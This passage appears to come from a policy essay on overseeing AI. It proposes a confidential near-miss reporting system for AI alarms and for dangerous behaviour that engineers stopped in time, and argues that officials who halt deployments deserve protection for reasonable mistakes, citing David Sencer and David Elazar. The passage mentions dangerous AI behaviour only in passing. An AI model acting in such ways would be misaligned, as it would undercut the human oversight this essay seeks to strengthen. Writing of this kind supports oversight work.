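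Near misses are useful because real emergencies are rare. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A similar system for AI could collect false alarms and dangerous behaviour that engineers stopped in time. Companies should report the total number of alarms along with the worrying cases, and OpenAI could start by publishing both for Control Room.

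Officials also need to know that they can make a reasonable mistake without losing their jobs. David Sencer, who directed the Center for Disease Control and had urged the 1976 campaign, was out of office within months of its suspension. Elazar resigned in 1974 after Israel's inquiry blamed him for failing to prepare for the October 1973 attack, although he had prepared that May for an attack that didn't come. An official who remembers only one of these cases will order a halt too late if it is Sencer's, or too readily if it is Elazar's.

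Reviewers should judge a decision by the evidence available when it was made, and should read the official's written reasons before learning how the case turned out. This standard should protect an official who waited for a second alarm that never came, as long as the risk of waiting was reasonable at the time, but not one who hid evidence, ignored an obvious check or used the halt for political ends.
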